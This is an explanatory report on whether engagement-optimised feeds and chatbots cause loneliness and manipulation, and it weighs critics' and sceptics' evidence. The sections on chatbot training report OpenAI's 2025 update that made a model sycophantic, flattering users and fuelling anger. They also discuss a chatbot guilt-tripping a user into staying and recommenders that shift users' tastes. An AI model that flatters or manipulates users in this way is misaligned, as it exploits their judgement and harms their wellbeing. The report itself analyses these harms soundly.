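# AI and the Risk of Social Isolation and Manipulation Online

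## How feeds and chatbots work, and what isolation and manipulation mean

Critics attribute social isolation and manipulation to two kinds of online software, recommender systems and chatbots. A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each available item, such as a post, video or advertisement, and ranks the items by those predictions. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all use one to produce their feeds. A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for an ongoing personal relationship. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, are built for many tasks, though some people also use them for company.

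Feeds and chatbots both have very large audiences. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, counted 3.58 billion people a day on its apps in December 2025 (Meta, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

Critics argue that companies tune these systems for engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. They say such systems can steer people against their own interests and replace time spent with other people. Sceptics think the harm is overstated. Others argue that a chatbot may benefit people who have little company.

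### How a feed ranks posts

The process is unusually visible at X, formerly Twitter, which published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X (2026) describes the May 2026 version roughly as follows.

1. When a user opens the feed, the system fetches the user's recent actions (posts liked, answered, shared) and facts such as which accounts the user follows.
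2. It collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. Others come from the whole platform: a model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
3. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.
4. A second model estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post and following its author, and also blocking, muting and reporting.
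5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ (weight × probability of the action). Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
6. It marks down authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and shows the posts with the highest scores.

The weights matter a great deal. X's description leaves out their values, but Twitter published a set in 2023. In that set a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* Take two invented posts. The first has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. The second has only a 2% chance of a like but also a 2% chance of a reply, and scores 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.55. The post that starts arguments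 beats the post that people enjoy, three to one. Those particular numbers are history, since platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

X's ranking formula includes no term for whether readers were glad to have seen a post or learned anything true from it. It treats lingering on a post the same whether the reader felt delight or dread. Users do have some influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that a predicted "not interested" weighed heavily in the 2023 formula, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

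The system adds whatever the user does next to the history it fetches at the next visit. Someone who lingers over one video about dieting will probably see more of them, and each further pause strengthens the prediction. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to increase engagement, and it uses the data from this loop. X has published part of its feed's code, but Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, doubted that this would clarify what the feed really does.

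### How companies build a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It becomes good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training then teaches it to be helpful.

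OpenAI describes this second stage in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then has the model respond to a prompt, rates the responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Like a feed's ranking, the rating is a weighted mix of signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

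In April 2025 OpenAI released an update whose training included a new signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. The updated model became markedly sycophantic. It agreed with, flattered and validated users more than was warranted, even fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A small group of users had tried the model before launch and seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the error to too much weight on short-term feedback.

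A company can steer a trained model with a system prompt, a set of written instructions sent to the model along with every message. OpenAI used one to tone down the flattery before it could replace the model. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to make two spoken versions of ChatGPT, one professional and one emotionally engaging.

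Memory is the newest part of how chatbots work. ChatGPT at first remembered little beyond what users told it to. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the company rebuilt the memory feature around that process in 2026. The system now gathers users' preferences and circumstances from many conversations and updates them over time. Users can read and correct a summary, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains how to switch memory off.

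### What they learn about people, and how they earn

A feed mostly infers what its users are like. X's system draws on the user's actions, followed topics, internet address and mutual followers. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, one developer's reading of the code on DEV Community, found a step that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score. A chatbot has less need to guess because people tell it about themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), trial participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information with a chatbot at an average of 68 out of 100. OpenAI may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

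Feeds make money from advertising. Ads brought in $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue in 2025. Its ad revenue rose 22% that year because it showed 12% more ads and charged an average of 9% more for each. When people spend more time in a feed, the platform can show them more ads and record more of their behaviour to target those ads.

Chatbot companies have relied more on subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same for five minutes a day as for five hours, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a subscription business has less reason than a feed to prolong sessions. But it needs customers to renew, and those who feel attached to a chatbot are presumably more likely to. Advertising makes a chatbot business more like a feed. OpenAI's ad business reached a yearly revenue rate of $1 billion within 200 days of launch, and the company also earns money from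 subscriptions, businesses and developers. It shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The ads can draw on the current conversation and, depending on the market and the user's settings, on wider use of ChatGPT, as reported in Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*. OpenAI says the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

### Loneliness, isolation and dependence

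Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants. Social isolation means having little contact with other people, whether or not one minds. Someone can be lonely in a crowded house or content living alone, so a product might change loneliness without changing isolation, or the reverse.

Researchers measure loneliness with questionnaires. Fang and colleagues used the ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its eight statements include "I lack companionship", and people rate each on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". Questionnaires on isolation measure social contact. On the Lubben Social Network Scale, for example, people report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month.

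Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling that one needs it and being distressed when separated from it. Problematic use is compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. Displacement means that a device replaces time with other people or help from them, and it doesn't require emotional attachment. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT instead of a classmate about an assignment loses a little social contact, even if they feel nothing for the software.

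### Manipulation, and whether it needs a manipulator

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it. Persuasion offers reasons and lets the person judge them, while coercion leaves judgement intact but removes the acceptable alternatives. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is going to bed. If the chatbot truthfully replies that her form is due at midnight, it is persuading her. If it threatens to publish her chats unless she stays, it is coercing her. If it says how lonely it will be without her, it is manipulating her, because it uses her guilt to keep her there and gives her no information about whether she should stay.

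Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Those who think it does can point out that a sad song changes people's moods and a patch of fog misleads drivers, yet nobody accuses either of manipulation. On their view, a manipulator has a purpose and chooses a way to achieve it. If a trained model has no such purpose, only the people who build or deploy it can manipulate users, and anyone who accuses them must show what they wanted or knew.

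Training favours some outputs over others because of how people respond to them. If guilt keeps users talking and the reward signal favours long conversations, a model can learn to make users feel guilty without anyone having asked for it, and this exploits the user's weakness even if nobody intended it. Something close to this happened with OpenAI's 2025 update. The company wrote that the model validated doubts and fuelled anger "in ways that were not intended". That would be an accident, perhaps a negligent one, under a definition of manipulation that requires intent, but it could count as manipulation under a definition based on the process that produced the behaviour.

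The second view risks covering too much, since a catchy tune also survives because people respond to it. One way to narrow it is to ask whether a system's behaviour depends on exploiting the person. For example, would the guilt-inducing replies disappear if training no longer rewarded them? Experimenters can test that, whereas a purpose inside a model is hard to test for. This report's definition does not require intent, which makes manipulation easier to study and leaves open who is to blame for it.

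### What different studies can show

A correlational study compares people without changing what they do. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, chatbots may cause loneliness, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first, but it cannot rule out that something else caused both.

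Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, so the groups differ on average only in the treatment. This supports causal conclusions only about what was randomly assigned. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. Participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum, so the finding that those who chatted longer ended up lonelier is only a correlation. Every participant also had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Loneliness fell slightly overall during the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain it.

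A trial that gives people a chatbot also reveals little about those who have relied on one for years. A deactivation experiment starts with people who already use a product. Randomly chosen users give it up for a time, and researchers compare them with users who keep it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, and used software to block more than thirty services. The comparison group abstained for a day so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study. This reduces the risk that one group drops out more often than the other, or that people give the answers they think the researchers want. It does not remove that risk, since people know whether they have been without ChatGPT for two weeks. The participants were also willing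 to give it up for $40 a week, and the most attached users may well have refused.

Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group. In Fang and colleagues' sample, loneliness averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with an SD of 0.77. Zhao and colleagues measured a fall in loneliness of about 0.10 SD, which would be 0.08 of a point on that scale. The average would fall by that much if six people in ten moved one of their eight answers one step toward less lonely.

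A 0.10 SD rise in loneliness is hardly noticeable for any one person, but it can still matter across a population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's loneliness rises by that much, the share of people above the threshold that used to mark the loneliest 2.3% grows to about 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter. Sceptics and critics can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same small effect.

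### How many adults use AI for company

Before a trial of chatbots, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the British census. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI as a companion, to socialise or for emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose assistants, while only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have used AI in these ways.

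Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play.

These findings are compatible, because one counts people and the other counts messages. Someone who sends forty messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce is included in the 33% but adds little to the 1.9%. In a single group, Zhao and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they collected, yet only a fifth of participants said they had never used AI socially. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is still some 50 million a day. The ChatGPT sample also left out deleted chats and users who gave their age as under 18, an important gap given that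 Kirk and colleagues cite reports of AI companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers.

Social use of chatbots seems to be growing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant but increasingly as a companion, and that companion use was overwhelmingly by voice. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that self-expression became much more visible during 2025, and that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tended to be longer than those about translation or making images.

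## The view that products built to hold attention cause the harm

Some critics blame the design of the products more than any particular post or user. Vivek Murthy took this position as US Surgeon General. In *Why I’m Calling for a Warning Label on Social Media Platforms* (2024), he wrote that push notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll "prey on developing brains and contribute to excessive use", and that the harms "are not a failure of willpower and parenting".

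The state attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 went further and alleged intent. Justia's *42 States Sue Meta Alleging Social Media Platforms Are Addictive* quotes their complaint, which describes a business model "focused on maximizing young users' time and attention". In August 2026, a lawyer for California told jurors that Meta had built its apps to "hook the users" and keep them on as long as possible, according to the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). Meta's lawyer conceded that some teenagers struggle to manage their time but said the company works to make its apps safer. Meta settled before the jury reached a verdict.

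The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch give the fullest statement of this view in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), where they say they are "making the case for the prosecution". They argue separately that social media is unsafe for adolescents now and that it substantially contributed to the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety during the 2010s. They concede that the second claim is harder to establish.

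### From watch time to loneliness

These arguments fit together as a causal chain:

1. A company measures what users do.
2. Its software learns what prolongs use.
3. The extra use displaces time with other people.
4. Users who become lonelier return more often, which gives the software more behaviour to learn from.

There is good evidence that companies measure and try to increase the time people spend on their products. Haidt and Rausch quote an internal email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram: "[o]ur overall goal remains total teen time spent". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their wellbeing. If users step away, he said, "they are not going to make any money", according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*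 (2026). Many of the internal documents became public through lawsuits, and lawyers choose the most damaging lines, so the documents are better evidence of what some managers wanted than of how often that goal took priority over others.

Platforms' published ranking formulas support the second link because they score posts by predicted engagement. The attorneys general allege in their complaint, as quoted in MediaPost's *States Sue Meta Over Social Media Addiction, Children's Privacy*, that once a young user has interacted with harmful content, the algorithm "feeds that user additional similar content". This could happen without anyone intending it if distressing posts hold attention, and field experiments can test whether they do.

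It is much less certain that social media displaces time with friends. Haidt and Rausch report that American teenagers average nearly five hours a day on social media and that time with friends fell rapidly well before COVID-19. They argue that this decline also hurts teenagers who never opened an account, because their friends are less available. But two trends can coincide without one causing the other. About two of those five hours go to YouTube, and some of that time may have replaced television rather than time with friends.

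The idea that lonelier users return more also needs evidence. Haidt and Rausch cite longitudinal studies in which falling wellbeing preceded heavier use, though they think the evidence that use leads to depression is stronger. U.S. Surgeon General Murthy's advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) calls the relationship "potentially bidirectional" and says most earlier research was correlational. Depression and general wellbeing are also imperfect measures of loneliness. A two-way relationship would help both sides of the argument, because it would make the cycle possible but would also mean that some of the unhappiness among heavy users preceded the heavy use.

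The same chain of causes could apply to chatbots if their training rewards replies that keep people talking. But Murthy, Haidt and the attorneys general based their case on social media, so each step needs separate evidence for chatbots.

### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people's choices don't always show what they prefer. Platforms tend to assume that they do, an assumption economists call revealed preference, and so treat longer use of a feed as a sign that users are getting what they want. Users might be, but the paper uses an example to show how this inference can fail. A party guest eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away.

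Some arithmetic shows how this could happen in a feed. Suppose a user continues after each item with probability p. The user always sees the first item, sees the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, so the expected number of items seen is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

- **Feed A** has p = 0.9, and each item is worth −0.1 to the user. The user sees 10 items on average, for a total value of −1.
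- **Feed B** has p = 0.5, and each item is worth +1. The user sees 2 items on average, for a total value of +2.

A system that maximises engagement picks Feed A, although the user would be better off with no feed at all.

Kleinberg and colleagues' own, richer model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's interests as what the user really wants. Here p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While still interested, the reflective self gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

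A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user sees 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. Adding the phases gives:

- expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Raising it lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, so that the user wants two items on average:

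| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

If a company kept raising p, use would triple while the benefit fell to zero. No one could detect the problem from session length alone, because better content also lengthens sessions by raising q.

The last row depends on the reflective self foreseeing how a visit will go. A user with that foresight would never open Feed A, so Feed A can hold the attention only of people who misjudge how much worse off the session will leave them.

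Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make users happy. This complicates the attorneys general's argument about profit, because a well-meaning or non-profit company could make the same mistake if it treated behaviour as proof of preference. The model also doesn't imply that maximising engagement is always harmful. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the feed that maximises engagement is close to the best one for users.

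Finding out which kind people have requires measurement. The Surgeon General's advisory cites an estimate that self-control problems, magnified by habit, may account for 31% of social media use. With the invented numbers in the table, that would put users near p = 0.5, where one item in three is unwanted but the user is still much better off overall.

Regret about social media seems to vary by platform. In a Harris Poll that Haidt and Rausch helped conduct, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never existed, compared with 34% for Instagram and 15% for YouTube. Yet YouTube also recommends videos by algorithm and takes up more of teenagers' time than TikTok does, so engagement optimisation alone can't explain the regret. Concern about what a platform does to other people can also lead someone to wish it didn't exist, even if they don't regret using it themselves.

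### Why users who regret their time might stay

One objection is that a company that wastes people's time will lose them, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this. Once a visit takes more from the user than it gives, the user goes "cold turkey" and engagement drops to zero. A company that tracks how many people return, as well as how long they stay, therefore has a commercial reason to stop short of that point. But it has no such reason to leave users with much benefit, since in the table the company does best at p = 0.8, where users gain nothing.

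Haidt and Rausch answer that people can be stuck on an app. They describe a 2023 study in which Leonardo Bursztyn's team asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the offer assumed that most other students on campus would quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay to have everyone leave. They had a reason to stay while others used the app, even though on average they would have preferred that nobody did. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that an app makes its users better off.

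This matters because the Kleinberg model treats W, the value of life away from the platform, as fixed. If friends have moved online, an evening offline may be worth less. If W is halved to 0.5 in the example above, the user will put up with ten unwanted items before staying away, up from four, and the longest session the company can get rises from six items to twelve. So if feeds do displace friendships, they also weaken the market check that is supposed to protect users, and lonelier people might return more without enjoying the feed more.

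### Changing what users want

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user's tastes as given. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender might gain by changing them. Some tastes are easier to serve, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them respond more strongly. A short-sighted recommender picks the item it expects to get the best response now. One trained to maximise engagement over many steps may accept a weaker response today if the item makes the user easier to engage later. By ordinary engagement measures, this is a success, even if the system has completely replaced the user's original tastes.

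Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who began with similar tastes. The simulation made users with certain other tastes more predictable and so easier to engage. A recommender that planned ahead drove users strongly towards one set of tastes and earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. But when the researchers scored the chosen items by users' original tastes, the planning recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. Penalising the planning recommender for shifting tastes lowered its engagement score to 5.28 but raised its score by the original tastes to 6.21.

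This shows only that the incentive exists in a simulation, which the researchers set up so that a planning system would act on it. They say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. X's published formula, which adds up predicted reactions to each post, looks more like their short-sighted system, which shifted tastes far less. A change of taste is also not always a loss. Someone who comes to love opera through recommendations would score badly when judged by their original preferences too. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compared users' tastes with how those tastes would have drifted under random recommendations, though they admit that this comparison can also flag harmless changes.

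People may also notice what is happening and resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion moves towards whatever they click on and drifts back when they stop. A user who always clicks ends up with a lasting shift towards the recommendations. A user who clicks less whenever the shift passes a chosen limit can contain it and still get some value from the platform. This defence only works if people know how far their opinions have moved and want to move them back, and a change in their preferences could remove that wish.

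### Why adolescents may be more exposed

The advisory describes ages 10 to 19 as a highly sensitive period of brain development. In early adolescence, as identity and self-worth form, young people are especially susceptible to peer opinions and peer comparison. Haidt and Rausch emphasize puberty. They say repeated experiences are more likely to alter brain development during that time. They also quote an internal TikTok document that says minors have "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively".

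In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, weaker impulse control would mean a higher p for the same feed. A 13-year-old may also be worse at foreseeing that a quick look will take two hours, which would make the decision to stay away less reliable. A teenager who leaves a platform alone may lose more than an adult would, because so much social life at that age runs through classmates. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a larger effect in adolescents, but they don't measure one. Sensitivity to peers can also make support from them more valuable. In a survey that the advisory cites, 58% of adolescents said social media helped them feel more accepted.

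Part of the case rests on who should bear the burden of proof. Murthy argued that doctors in an emergency cannot wait for perfect information, and he wanted labels to remind families that social media "has not been proved safe". Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the civil-court standard of whether harm is more likely than not. They reason that restricting social media by mistake would mainly make children wait to use it, perhaps until 16, while allowing it by mistake could leave millions with worse mental health. But waiting would harm some children more than they allow. The advisory says that online peer support can be especially important for young people from racial, sexual and gender minorities. Even if caution is the better policy, that does not establish whether feeds make teenagers lonelier.

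## The view that the harm is overstated

Sceptics think Haidt and other critics have made a large claim on weak evidence. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She thinks the platforms need considerable reform and calls many of Haidt's proposals reasonable, but she disputes the claim that social media is driving an epidemic of mental illness.

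### Small correlations and flexible analyses

Much of the early evidence came from large surveys that asked teenagers about both their screen use and their mood. Researchers analyzing such data can choose whether to measure well-being by depression, self-esteem or happiness, whether to count television or texting as technology use, and whether to adjust for family background. Someone who tries several combinations and publishes only one may pick the most striking result without being dishonest.

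Specification-curve analysis addresses this by running every defensible analysis, or a large sample of them. Its inventors tried it on a paper that argued hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Most gave a result in the same direction as the paper's, but few were statistically significant, and the full set of results looked no different from what chance would produce.

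In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied the method to data on 355,358 adolescents from three American and British surveys. Orben describes the steps in *Improving Transparency*.

1. **List the choices.** In the British survey, adolescents answered 24 questions about their well-being and carers answered 25. Any combination from either set could serve as the measure, which gives (2²⁴ − 1) + (2²⁵ − 1) = 50,331,646 measures. With six measures of technology use, and a choice of whether to adjust for background, that makes 603,979,752 analyses. Orben ran 20,004 of them.
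2. **Run them and find the median.** Each analysis produces a β, the difference in well-being, in SDs, that goes with one SD more technology use.
3. **Compare with chance.** Orben removed the link between technology and well-being from the data, drew 500 random samples and repeated the whole exercise on each.
4. **Compare with ordinary life.** She ran the same analysis for things such as sleep, bullying and diet.

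The median association between technology use and well-being (β) was −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. None of the 500 artificial samples produced a median as large, so chance was a poor explanation. But technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. In the British data, wearing glasses was linked to low well-being about one and a half times as strongly as technology use was. In one American survey, the link was nearly as strong for eating potatoes as for technology use, and more than four times as strong for being bullied. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

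She also checked an earlier study by Jean Twenge, who often writes with Haidt. For social media, Twenge's choices gave a more negative result than about 88% of the alternatives.

The very low figures also depend on analytic choices. "Technology" included television, games and owning a computer. For social media alone, the median in the British survey was −0.056. Haidt's *Academic Articles* lists a 2022 reply he wrote with Twenge and others, a specification-curve analysis that linked social media to poor mental health, especially among girls. Adjusting for background made an even bigger difference, shrinking the British median from −0.068 to −0.005. Sceptics can argue that family circumstances therefore explain most of the link. But the adjustments covered closeness to parents and attitudes to school, and if heavy use damages those, adjusting for them hides part of the harm.

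### Unhappy users and unreliable answers

A correlation may also arise because poor mental health leads to more social media use. Odgers argued that studies following young people over time suggest that those who already have mental-health problems use social media more, or use it differently. One study she has cited followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents for six years. Depressive symptoms predicted slightly more social media use later, but the researchers found no evidence that social media use predicted later depressive symptoms.

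Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, responded with *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review of six such studies. The review pointed out that the Finnish researchers had asked how often teenagers chatted and shared pictures, not how long they spent on social media. In a newer American study, a rise in a child's use above their own average predicted more depressive symptoms a year later (β of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years), but depressive symptoms did not predict later use.

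In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on social media use in adolescence*, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, dismissed effects of that size as probable statistical noise. Chance alone is not a very good explanation, since the margins of error excluded zero in both years. But something else in a child's life, such as trouble at home, could have raised both social media use and distress. Odgers's suggestion that distress leads to use, and not the reverse, is now harder to maintain. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) describe the relationship as running in both directions in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical paper that Przybylski co-wrote.

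Most of this research relies on people's own estimates of their use, which Mansfield and colleagues call imprecise and prone to bias. They also object that "screen time" combines schoolwork with entertainment. Orben found that different measures of use agreed poorly, and that retrospective self-reports had the most negative correlations with well-being. In the British survey, the median link nearly disappeared when carers, rather than adolescents, rated well-being. Unhappy teenagers may answer every question more negatively, or carers may miss much of their unhappiness.

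Poor measurement doesn't only help the sceptics, though. Random error makes a correlation look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences between people. If the true correlation were −0.10 and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, researchers would find a correlation of about −0.06. Better records could reveal a stronger link or none at all. Mansfield and colleagues want platforms to share such records with independent scientists, and they disclose that two of them are contributing to a research collaboration with Meta.

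### The dispute over Ferguson's meta-analysis

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation. In 2024 Ferguson published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments, most of which had asked some participants to reduce or quit social media. A meta-analysis averages results across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On average, people assigned to use less social media ended up better off by about 0.09 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, included zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined Haidt and Twenge's causal claims.

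Haidt and Rausch replied in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (After Babel, 2024). They objected that Ferguson had averaged studies of a day's abstinence with studies of a month's, and with studies in which people looked at Facebook for ten minutes in a laboratory. When they regrouped his figures by length, people who cut down for at least two weeks were better off, and those who cut down for less than a week were worse off. They attributed the early dip to withdrawal, but it could equally be that people miss their friends at first and then find other ways to reach them.

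Ferguson's data also contained mistakes. He counted one laboratory study as strong evidence in social media's favour because participants who used it felt better than those who had to sit alone and do nothing for half an hour. David Stein, an independent researcher writing for After Babel, showed that changing this figure alone made the overall average statistically significant. Ferguson acknowledged errors in some sample sizes. But Stein thought even the corrected data gave only very weak evidence for any argument, because Ferguson had combined outcomes as different as loneliness and self-esteem into one number per study.

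In *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, Matthew Jané (2024), an outsider to the dispute, reproduced Ferguson's average and criticised both sides. He faulted Ferguson for treating the average as if it were a single true effect, and estimated that the true effects of 95% of such experiments would lie between −0.41 and 0.59. He also faulted Haidt and Rausch for choosing their groups after the results were known. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, Jané (2024) added that changing Haidt and Rausch's cut-off from "two weeks or more" to "more than two weeks" roughly halved the effect. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, found a similar reversal with a cut-off of one week, but they used Ferguson's faulty figures.

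Two later meta-analyses, *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), did not depend on those figures.

| Analysis | Evidence | Average benefit of cutting down, in SDs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 experiments | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| After Babel, regrouped | 10 experiments of two weeks or more | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
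| After Babel, regrouped | 4 experiments of under a week | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) |
| After Babel, corrected | 25 of Ferguson's experiments | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 experiments, 7,160 people | 0.22 for depression (0.12 to 0.32) |

Ferguson's claim that the average effect is no different from zero has not held up well, but the sceptics' more modest claim that it is small has. Burnell and colleagues themselves called the support for restriction weak, and the sceptic Mike Males regards any effect up to 0.2 as trivial. Nearly all the participants were college students or other adults, so the trials provide little evidence about 13-year-olds. The trials also mostly test what happens when one person leaves and their friends stay, which could understate the benefit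 of everyone leaving together.

### What an average can hide

Haidt and Rausch say that social media contributes to mental health problems "at least in some substantial minority of adolescent users". A small average is compatible with that. Suppose social media lowers well-being by 0.09 SD on average, close to Ferguson's figure. Any of these would produce it:

- Everyone loses 0.09 SD.
- 9% of users lose a full SD, and nothing happens to the rest.
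- 20% lose a full SD, 11% gain a full SD, and nothing happens to the rest.

A full standard deviation is a large change, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the bottom sixth. Yet these cases would look the same in a trial that reported only averages.

The spread of scores could in principle help tell the cases apart. If the harm in the second case were unrelated to people's earlier happiness, the standard deviation among users would rise by about 4%, since √(1 + 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 1.04. But a trial would need roughly 5,000 people for a difference that small to reach twice its standard error, and the 35 experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis averaged about 205 participants.

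None of this is evidence that a badly harmed minority exists. A company could use the same arithmetic to claim that the average hides people its app had greatly helped. To support the claim of a harmed minority, researchers need to say in advance who is vulnerable and then repeatedly find larger effects in those people. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* provides tentative evidence of this pattern. Cutting down on social media reduced anxiety more in studies whose participants had started out as heavier users, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

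Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop using social media despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her argument that using the word precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

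### Earlier alarms, and the new one about chatbots

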